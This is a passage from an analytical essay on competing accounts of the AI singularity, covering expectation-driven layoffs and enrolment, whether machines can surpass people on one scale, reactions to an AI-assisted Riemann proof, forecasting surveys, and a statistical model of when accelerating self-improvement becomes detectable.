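Jedlička's first mechanism is interpretation. People respond to what they think AI is doing, so whether the public blames AI for a company's layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

Interpretation matters politically when people organise around it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy. Personal relationships with AI could draw people to both sides, since some may grow attached to AI companions while others may resent systems that seem to limit their freedom and try to win it back.

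His historical examples include the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12) and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. Both are good evidence that people resist new technology, but weaker evidence that expectation can cause upheaval, because the rioters attacked machines that employers had already installed. Marx is a closer precedent. He forecast a conflict between workers and capitalists, and both his followers and their opponents organised around it.

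Lock-in can make the effects of an expectation outlast the expectation itself. Jedlička's example is the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a fight between British railway companies over track width and bound later builders to the result. A mistaken forecast about AI could have similarly lasting effects. If a university closes its translation department because it expects machines to do all the translating, the staff will have found other work by the time anyone discovers the mistake.

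Uneven adoption makes a single worldwide break less likely. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both deployment and much of the public discussion. The same expectation might therefore cause a revolt in one country and hardly any reaction in another. The social singularity might have different dates for different people, like the horizon in the foresight account.

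These mechanisms don't explain why the change should be sudden, so Jedlička points to threshold models of collective behaviour, such as one published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978. Suppose 100 companies are each considering whether to replace staff with AI. The first will do so whatever the others do, the second once one other company has, the third once two have, and so on. The first company acts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have cut staff. But if we change only the second company, so that it waits for two others instead of one, no company follows the first.

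Two industries with almost identical beliefs about AI could therefore behave completely differently, even with the same AI capabilities. An observer who knew only the average company's attitude couldn't predict how either industry would behave. This fits Jedlička's view that the timing of a social singularity is very hard to predict.

### Predictions that prevent themselves

Jedlička also argues that the idea of a technological singularity can defeat itself if it alarms people enough that they prevent the singularity. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". The millennium bug may be an example. Programmers warned in the 1990s that software that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments repaired much of it, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the danger was ever serious.

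If a campaign against advanced AI succeeded, the forecasters would look wrong even if they had been right about what would have happened otherwise. Self-fulfilling prophecies mislead in the opposite direction because, as Merton observed, the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. In both cases, the outcome does not show whether the original belief was justified.

Jedlička also allows for outcomes other than prevention: people may ignore the warnings and cross the technical threshold anyway, or authorities may suppress an upheaval and so entrench the existing order. Whether people could reverse course after crossing the threshold is a further question.

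### A Tuesday in 2034

Six months before Jedlička's paper, Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, used the phrase "social singularity" for a similar idea and put a date on the singularity. The essay is partly a joke, with a countdown that claims to be accurate to the millisecond, but the method is clear enough to assess. Pedersen took five series of data and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

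x(t) = k/(T − t) + c

This is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at date T. Each series has its own k and c, which set the curve's scale and height.

Fitting all five series together doesn't produce a date. If T is very distant, the curve is almost straight over the few years with data, and a straight line fits noisy data quite well, so the best-fitting T is always the latest date in the search range. Pedersen therefore tried every date on each series separately, and counted a series only if the fit peaked at some finite date and then worsened.

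| Series | What it measures | Peak at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU scores | Results on a standard exam for language models | No |
| Tokens per dollar | How much text a dollar buys from a model, on a logarithmic scale | No |
| Release intervals | Time between leading models | No |
| Copilot share | Share of code written by AI | No |
| "Emergent" papers | Papers about emergent AI behaviour in the past 12 months on arXiv, an online repository | Yes, in 2034 |

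The date therefore comes entirely from one count of papers. Pedersen checked this by leaving out each series in turn. The date moved only when the paper count was left out, and then it went to the edge of the search range. After a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

Even for that one series, the rule can't distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from ordinary exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year might stand at 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The curve 12/(4 − t) − 2 passes through all three points and becomes infinite in year 4, so the series would pass Pedersen's test. Repeating the exercise with years 1 to 3 would give year 5. The rule detects upward curvature, which exponential curves also have, and Pedersen had dismissed those curves at the outset because they never reach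 infinity.

Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. The data don't support the first half of this:

- MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, and the best models in the data were already near 90, so the exam could hardly register faster progress. Companies have since replaced those models.
- A straight line on a logarithmic scale, as for tokens per dollar, represents exponential growth.
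- The Copilot series has two points, and a curve with two adjustable numbers passes through any two points perfectly, whatever the date.

Pedersen admits most of these problems. The remaining finding is that the number of papers on emergent behaviour has grown faster than linearly. That might reflect excitement, a growing number of researchers, a fashionable word, or models that surprise people more often. Pedersen interprets 2034 as the date when people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines, but a count of papers doesn't measure that.

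### Layoffs made in advance

Pedersen argues more convincingly that people already act on what they expect of AI. He cites a finding in Harvard Business Review that companies were cutting staff because of AI's potential rather than its performance. If so, the layoffs are the kind of behaviour that could add up to a social singularity.

Expectations of job cuts from AI have exceeded the cuts reported. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later only 14 per cent reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), so most organisations that expected cuts appear not to have made them. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the year to come rose to 39 per cent.

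In Europe, 28 per cent of nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers reported cuts linked to "actual or anticipated" AI use, up from 13 per cent in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Because the question combines actual and anticipated use, the results don't distinguish cuts that followed AI use from cuts made in expectation of it.

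The reasons American employers give for job cuts are an unreliable guide to AI's role in them. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced cuts and the reasons given. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports the firm's figures for cuts attributed to AI as 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness didn't change that much between those months. The swings may come from a few large announcements, or from changes in which explanation sounds best.

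There are at least four other explanations for these layoffs:

- **AI as an excuse.** Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026) quotes the researcher Fabian Stephany, who doubted that layoffs blamed on AI came from real gains in efficiency and suspected companies of using AI "to make good excuses".
- **The cost of AI.** Some technology firms are moving money from salaries to AI investment, as CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports. A firm may then lose staff to AI's cost without expecting it to do their jobs.
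- **The economy.** By the end of October, employers had blamed market and economic conditions for 130,531 cuts in 2026 and AI for 121,401, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026).
- **Actual use.** Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025 the adopters' employment had fallen 11 per cent further behind its earlier path than that of other firms. The gap came from small firms that hired fewer people, and not from layoffs.

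The Danish result doesn't rule out expectation, because a firm may leave a post empty if it expects AI to fill it soon. But these firms had at least tried the technology.

The overall effect also seems small so far. Infobae reports that in an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers, 11 per cent of firms that used AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 per cent of firms that didn't use it. Of the AI users that made cuts, 9 per cent called AI a major factor, or about 1 per cent of all firms using AI. These cuts don't yet amount to a break, though they may be early signs of one.

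Some layoffs made in expectation of large gains from AI may be small-scale self-defeating prophecies, because they may lose the company some of those gains. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employees' job reviews alongside companies' results. They argue that layoffs in AI's name turn the remaining staff against it, and that staff attitudes are among the best predictors of whether AI makes a firm more productive.

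### Students and voters

Students choose a degree based on the job market they expect several years ahead, so enrolment should respond to expectation sooner than employment does. Undergraduate enrolment in computer science at American four-year institutions fell by 12.4 per cent in autumn 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) puts the two-year decline at 18.4 per cent for undergraduates and 27.1 per cent for graduate students.

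Students could have made this choice without expecting a singularity. Unemployment among recent computer science graduates was already 7 per cent in 2024, and companies have cut many entry-level coding jobs since. Michigan Public (2026) also attributes part of the decline in autumn 2025 to visa restrictions, which reduced the number of foreign students. The 2026 figures are preliminary and come from 46 per cent of the institutions that report their data.

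Students moved to engineering and the health professions, where enrolment rose by more than 6 per cent each. Someone who thought machines were about to surpass people at everything would have little reason to switch from computer science to engineering. The pattern fits a narrower belief that AI will take over routine programming.

The votes on data centres in November 2026 are even weaker evidence. Someone might vote against a data centre out of fear of what AI will become, or because it would use a lot of electricity, as an aluminium smelter would. Votes that block construction could slow AI down, and so meet Jedlička's requirement that a response redirect its development, but still fail the requirement that expectation of a threshold caused the response. Polls asking these voters for their reasons would help show whether it did.

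Expectation may drive the building of data centres more than it drives opposition to them. According to IBTimes UK, Goldman Sachs estimates that data-centre building has added 319,000 American construction jobs since 2022, above the industry's trend. Companies build for expected as well as current demand, so some of those jobs exist because of what investors think AI will become, and the buildings will remain even if those investors are wrong.

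### Whether this changes the subject

An obvious objection is that this account changes the subject. Someone who asks whether machines have surpassed people isn't asking about layoffs and university admissions. Companies spent huge sums because they feared the millennium bug, but that spending was not the computer failure they feared.

Defenders of the social account can reply that Vinge changed the subject much earlier, when he made superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Ulam recalled von Neumann speaking of human affairs, not intelligent machines. A sudden change in how people work and govern themselves is arguably closer to the original idea than a machine passing a threshold in a laboratory.

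The reply is right that Ulam's sentence is a precedent for locating the singularity in society, but Ulam attributed it to the ever faster progress of technology, not to people's beliefs about where technology was heading. The social account is also incomplete unless it specifies what people expect, which on Jedlička's definition is the technical threshold.

Jedlička can accept this, because he treats the two singularities as partly independent events and doesn't ask anyone to give up the technical one. The objection is much stronger against the joke at the top of Pedersen's essay, in which one astronaut asks whether the singularity is just humans freaking out and another replies that it always has been.

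## Whether machines surpass people on one scale and at one moment

The recognition account needs a moment at which machines surpass people, because that is what people are supposed to recognise. Versions of the capability account that date the singularity from superintelligence need one too, and Jedlička's social singularity requires people to expect such a threshold. All of them assume that "machines have surpassed people" can become true on a particular date. That makes sense for two runners on one track, but less sense for a mathematician and a taxi driver, neither of whom has surpassed the other because they are skilled at different things.

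### The objection that there is no ladder

Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that saying machines "surpass" people wrongly treats human and machine intelligence as the same kind of thing. Human intelligence belongs to a living body, which learns continuously by acting and gets its goals from needs such as food, sleep and company. A language model has no body or needs, and its parameters stay fixed after training. It can draft a contract better than nearly anyone and still fail at tasks any child can do. They conclude that nobody can say which is more intelligent, because there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

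Riemer and Peter also explain why people place machines and humans on one scale. Language models talk like people, so people assume that there is a mind behind the words and that it is catching up with theirs. They call this "anthropomorphic seduction", and they think it made the Hugging Face break-in sound like an awakening rather than a security failure.

The difference in kind doesn't prevent a comparison. Aeroplanes have no muscles or feathers, but they fly faster than birds. The uneven performance is a more serious problem. Suppose a person scores 6 out of 10 at proving theorems and 6 at housework, while a machine scores 10 and 3. The machine is ahead by 6.5 to 6 if both abilities count equally, but behind by 5.8 to 6 if theorems count for only 40 per cent. Facts about the machine and the person don't determine how much theorems should count.

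But if the machine's housework score rises to 7, it is ahead however the abilities are weighted. So Riemer and Peter go too far when they treat the question as having no answer. Even without a single scale, machines could surpass people by being better at everything. Until then, "surpassed" has no definite meaning unless someone specifies which abilities count and how much.

Anthropomorphic seduction is mainly a problem for the recognition account, because it distorts people's judgement. It can't explain a machine's success on a test that a computer marks.

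### How uneven the abilities are

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI reported the result and said the best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent.

Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of new models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent. Astra scored 100 per cent in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, so even the score for a single ability depends partly on the software around the model.

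Physical tasks are harder for these models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

The models do worst at judging research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so Astra was probably guessing. The test also can't detect a machine whose judgement is better than the experts', because it would lose marks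 whenever it disagreed with them.

In *The Singularity Is Not an Event*, Robinson treats this unevenness as normal and describes the singularity as a "rolling frontier" that machines cross one field at a time, as they did with chess in 1997 and Go in 2016. People first dismiss each crossing as a special case. Robinson expects them later to make the opposite mistake and announce that the whole singularity has arrived when machines have crossed in only one more field. But Robinson also describes the remaining fields as "simply earlier on the same curve", which again puts every field on a single scale. Success at chess and Go doesn't show that every other field will follow.

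Robinson allows for exceptions. In nine experiments with more than 6,200 participants, people rated identical supportive messages as more caring when they believed a person had written them. Better writing can't close that gap. If "better at everything" includes comforting people who know the comfort comes from a machine, machines may never surpass people.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a smoother pattern in ordinary work. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. Performance rose gradually across many tasks, with little sign of AI suddenly mastering one narrow group after another. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues,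 they will succeed at most text tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

The forecast for 2030 doesn't directly contradict Robinson's picture, because it is about work of minimally sufficient quality, while Robinson's examples are about beating the best people. Machines could become adequate at most kinds of office work at about the same time and still take decades to surpass the best workers, field by field.

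### The Riemann proof and the argument over it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines long, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and specialists confirmed the next day that it was correct. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that nobody yet knows *why* the theorem is true.

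Musk responded on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). He named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post (El Cronista, 2026).

One theorem is not enough to make Musk's first sentence true. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* gives the usual definition of superintelligence as software that exceeds human cognitive capacities in every domain, and Bostrom's version requires "practically every field". If one field were enough, Deep Blue would have been a superintelligence in 1997. Musk would also have to show that Claude surpassed people by itself, rather than together with Alpöge. That matters less on Vinge's account, in which superhuman intelligence could come from people and computers working closely together. Musk's second sentence needs a further argument,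 because a superintelligence might not start a runaway loop.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that robots can't come close to doing what an 8-year-old can do without training, according to NDTV (2026).

If superintelligence has to be better in every domain, one real failure refutes Musk's claim, though LeCun would have to show that driving and handling objects are among the domains that count. He would need much more to refute a claim based on Bostrom's definition, which tolerates some gaps. His examples don't bear on recursive self-improvement, since a system that can't drive might still design its successor.

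Level 5 is also a strange standard for surpassing people, because it requires a car to drive without human intervention in all conditions, including some in which many people wouldn't drive. A car could be safer than human drivers on every road where it operates and still not reach Level 5. One user told LeCun that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers.

LeCun's argument about learning is stronger. He said that companies have billions of hours of driving data, while the teenager has 20 hours of practice. Another user objected that the teenager had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 99,000 hours, which is still about a ten-thousandth of a billion. This is good evidence that machines learn some things far less efficiently than people do, but it doesn't show that they end up worse drivers.

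Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the argument that Musk's post lacked. He started with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school pupils that models began to ace in December 2024. He argued that its hardest problems demand more raw intelligence than most engineering or business work, so AI struggled in those fields because it lacked knowledge and context. Over the next two years, developers supplied much of both, and models became good at coding and cybersecurity. Wang considers the Riemann hypothesis harder than the hardest problems in nearly every major field, so he concludes that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*).

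Wang's argument assumes that intellectual difficulty is one scale, so that a system able to solve the hardest problem can solve all the easier ones once it has the right knowledge and tools. Astra's results make that doubtful. Choosing between two research proposals is easier than solving the hardest FrontierMath problems for the people who do both, but not for the models. Wang would have to show that this difference, too, comes from a lack of know-how.

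He would also have to show that the remaining gaps are small. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, Wang thinks many physicists would consider the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. But building the bomb took years, vast factories and tens of thousands of workers. Knowing the physics was a small part of the job, and most of the rest was "plumbing" and "experimentation".

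Still, Wang's reasoning fits the past two years fairly well. A sceptic who said in December 2024 that performance in school mathematics was no guide to performance in programming would have been wrong about what followed.

### Whether one decisive ability is enough

Supporters of the capability account can better answer the ladder objection by saying that their argument doesn't need a ladder. Good defined his machine as surpassing people at every intellectual activity, but his argument used only one, the design of machines. If AI systems become good enough at AI research to sustain the loop, it doesn't matter whether they can drive, cook or write novels. The loop might supply those abilities later.

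*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which all but two participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, although they disagreed widely about its timing and speed. They expected AI to help with programming first, then take over parts of the research under human direction, and finally carry out whole research projects.

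Those stages show that AI research also combines several abilities, including writing code, choosing questions, running experiments and judging what the results mean. A system might be far better than people at writing code but no better than chance at some of the others, and the slowest part could then delay the rest.

AI research also differs from the Riemann proof in how quickly feedback arrives. Lean can reject a faulty step at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers may wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. In a pilot study it cites, forecasters gave only an 18 per cent chance that six years of progress would soon happen in two, even in scenarios where AI outperforms people on month-long research projects.

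Despite these objections, the decisive-ability argument still holds in a narrower form, which requires AI to be good enough at every part of AI research that can't wait for people. That requirement is much weaker than surpassing people at everything, but considerably stronger than proving hard theorems.

### What happens when researchers have to name a date

Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how well people understand "surpassing" as a single event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in October 2023. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage,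 such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what was feasible rather than what companies would adopt.

Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. They were 69 years apart. Earlier and later surveys in the series found similar gaps:

| Survey | Even chance of every task by | Even chance of every occupation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
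| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest figures come from 1,580 researchers surveyed in December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates, while people asked only about "every task" may have pictured a typical task.

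A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some researchers were asked to name the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do "every task", and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked how likely this was by particular years, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away.

The answers were also inconsistent about mathematics, because researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, three years after they expected it to do every task. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about three years. Researchers most often named computing and mathematical jobs as the last that would be automated.

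These inconsistent forecasts show that asking experts when machines will surpass people, without specifying the tasks, doesn't produce a usable date. They don't rule out a single moment when it happens, because the inconsistency is in people's forecasts and not in the machines.

A narrower question doesn't necessarily produce an earlier predicted date. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The question excludes LeCun's robots. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050, assuming it happens this century. The median expert thought that 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the date by which the chance reaches 50 per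 cent is somewhat later.

In the panel's question, the definition is about capability, but the forecast is for when more than half the panel will agree that such AI exists. A forecaster who expects machines to meet the definition in 2035 and experts to argue about it for ten years should therefore answer 2045.

Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give earlier dates than these surveys, putting AGI in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. That is a good reason to suspect that the surveys' dates are too late.

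Some researchers think parts of the transition have already happened. In October 2026, before the Riemann proof, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent said that AGI exists, 5.9 per cent that superintelligence exists, and 26.2 per cent that AI can already improve itself recursively, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is small, but at least a few respondents must believe that self-improvement came before AGI, which fits the decisive-ability argument better than the idea that AI advances along a single scale.

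### Ten tasks instead of one scale

A checklist avoids the need for a single scale. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on one in December 2024 as the basis for a bet. The first four tasks are ones that ordinary adults might manage, the next two require experts, and the last four are at the limit of human ability:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
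2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books;
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
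10. translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, in the opinion of judges he and Marcus both accept. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity, while Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost.

The rule gives a clear date without requiring machines to be better at everything. But there are 56 ways to complete at least eight tasks. One AI might qualify without being able to write good books or screenplays, and another without being able to follow films or novels, yet the bet treats them alike. The list also leaves out physical tasks, so LeCun's objections wouldn't affect the result. The omission of AI research is more serious, because a self-improvement loop could start while Marcus was still winning the bet.

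In mid-2026, before the Riemann proof, Marcus, who is a party to the bet, counted no more than two tasks as done. The proof doesn't clearly complete either of the two tasks closest to it. Alpöge's involvement is a problem for task 9, though judges could reasonably disagree about whether the proof completes that task. Task 10 requires AI to translate existing proofs, with a suggested test of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

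Expectations about the ninth task vary widely. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff but only 39 per cent of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, doubt that any checklist would mark an important date. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed the world almost at once. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as unmistakable or to have such an immediate effect.

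They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- **Effects on the world**, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. This depends on society as well as the machine. An AI can't outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run trials on patients.
- **Internal workings**, such as whether a system really understands cause and effect. Researchers struggle to observe these, and a system could transform the economy without them.
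- **Performance on tests.** Developers can build systems that do well on the tests but aren't much use outside them.

The first point matters most for the singularity. If surpassing people depends on permission, equipment and training as well as ability, the same model could surpass doctors in one country but not in another. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people can identify AGI only after seeing its effects. They expect those effects to take decades to spread through the economy.

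Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against treating AGI as a milestone is weaker when applied to recursive self-improvement. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it or regulators to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to limit how much this speeds up research, but they accept they could be wrong and recommend early warning systems. They also point out that AGI and recursive self-improvement could each occur without the other. So even if they are right about AGI, recursive self-improvement could still be a milestone, at least on the capability account.

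### If machines surpass people piecemeal

The capability account changes least if its supporters define the singularity by the self-improvement loop. They can then ask whether machines contribute enough to their own development to speed up progress, without comparing machines with people. Supporters who define it by superintelligence have more trouble, because they must either list the fields that count or accept that the date depends on whichever field machines master last.

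On the foresight account, the horizon would differ by subject as well as by observer. A mathematician might be unable to guess which theorems AI will prove next year, while a plumber could still predict next year's work well. These horizons would soon merge if AI made discoveries in one field that transformed others, but nobody would find the whole future unpredictable all at once.

Piecemeal progress helps the recognition account in one respect. People could agree to treat some mixture of abilities as surpassing humanity, and their agreement would set a single moment even though the abilities arrive at different times. The law does something similar with children, who also mature unevenly but become adults on a single birthday because courts and schools need a date. The agreement would be a convention, so another society could choose a different mixture and date without being wrong about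 machines.

A social singularity could still be sudden, because people readily generalize from one impressive result. Wang's post was viewed more than 6 million times within a day, according to Tesla Mag. If enough of those readers decided that a machine that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would soon be able to do their jobs, they might all change their plans at once, even if the machine still couldn't drive a car.

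## Whether anyone could tell that the singularity had begun

In July 2026, Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole to illustrate that nothing marks the crossing. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom as saying that to someone gliding over the event horizon, "everything still seems the same as before". Vinge similarly wrote in 1993 that the event that set off the singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible.

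These remarks suggest an argument against the recognition account. If the singularity can begin before anyone notices, then being noticed can't be what makes it happen. This begs the question, because a defender of the account would say that nothing had begun until people noticed. Better support comes from how people date other things they were slow to notice. In December 2008 the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007, and nobody concluded that it had started with the announcement. If historians one day date the singularity to 2026, a year in which most people doubted it, they will be treating it the same way. But they could equally decide that everyone who announced it in 2026 was wrong.

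The black hole is a poor guide to what people could detect, though. The position of its event horizon depends on which light will ever escape, and so partly on what falls in later. No instrument the falling person carries can find it. A singularity defined as a point of no return would be similar, because whether people can still turn back depends on what happens next. But people can measure a self-improvement loop while it is happening. How soon those measurements could reveal an acceleration is a statistical problem, and Li and colleagues solved a simple version of it in October 2026.

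### What an ideal observer could tell

In their version of the growth model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random moments. The observer in their test is much better informed than any real one. This observer sees every improvement and the exact time it arrives, counting from a known starting date. The observer also knows how often improvements arrive at first, and how much each one would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to choose between two hypotheses:

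- **Steady progress.** Improvements go on arriving at the same average rate. Each multiplies capability by the same factor, so capability grows exponentially.
- **Accelerating progress.** Each improvement raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

At first the two look almost identical. Improvements arrive irregularly even when the average rate is constant, so a run of short gaps may be luck. The difference builds up, however. Let ℓ be the amount that each improvement adds to the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements, the two hypotheses disagree about that logarithm by kℓ. The evidence from each gap is roughly proportional to the square of the disagreement, so after n improvements the total is about

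S = ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

The observer's best method is to compare how probable the recorded gaps are on each hypothesis. When the improvements are small, the logarithm of that ratio lies on average S/2 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of √S. To be wrong only 5 per cent of the time, whichever hypothesis is true, the observer needs the average to be 1.645 standard deviations from zero. That means S/2 = 1.645√S, or S = 4 × 1.645². Substituting for S gives

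n = (12 × 1.645²/ℓ²)^(1/3) ≈ 3.19/ℓ^(2/3)

This is the cube-root law.

Suppose that each improvement raises capability by 5 per cent, and that the arrival rate grows as capability to the power 0.39, the amount by which the exponent r exceeded 1 in the earlier worked example. Then

ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.05 ≈ 0.019

and n comes to about 45. With the same starting pace as before, about three improvements arrive in the first month. The first 45 take 9.7 months on average if progress is accelerating, and would take 14.3 months if it were steady. Capability reaches infinity after an average of 16.8 months, so the observer decides with about 7 months left. By then capability has grown ninefold, but the pace of progress has only a little more than doubled, which is why the acceleration is so hard to distinguish from luck.

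Li and colleagues give the exact number of improvements needed for other sizes of improvement, including 130 at 1 per cent and 30 at 10 per cent. The formula gives 129 and 29, one too low in each case, so the exact number at 5 per cent is probably 46.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average time to the decision | Average time left | Capability by then | Pace of progress by then |
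|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 3.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 5% | about 45 | 9.7 months | 7.1 months | 9 times | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 17 times | 3 times |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 512 times | 11 times |

Acceleration is easier to detect when progress comes in small improvements, because the same amount of growth then gives an observer more gaps between improvements to measure. If progress comes in a few large steps, it is nearly over before the observer can be confident that it is accelerating.

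Whether this counts as noticing in time depends on the capability account's threshold. If the singularity begins when the feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress, it began at month 0, and even the ideal observer notices almost ten months late. If it begins when progress reaches ten times its old speed, the observer who sees 5 per cent improvements knows well in advance, while the one who sees doublings finds out just afterwards. So Bostrom's comparison fits some versions of the capability account much better than others.

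Real observers are worse off, partly because they don't know the starting rate exactly. Li and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that someone who had to estimate it from the same gaps would need about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the 5 per cent example that means 71 improvements, which take about 12.5 months, and capability grows 32-fold in that time. Real observers also don't know how strong the acceleration would be, and no fixed number of improvements can rule out every possible strength, since a weak enough acceleration looks just like steady progress. They would also repeat the test as new improvements arrived, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, so the 5 per cent error rate no longer applies.

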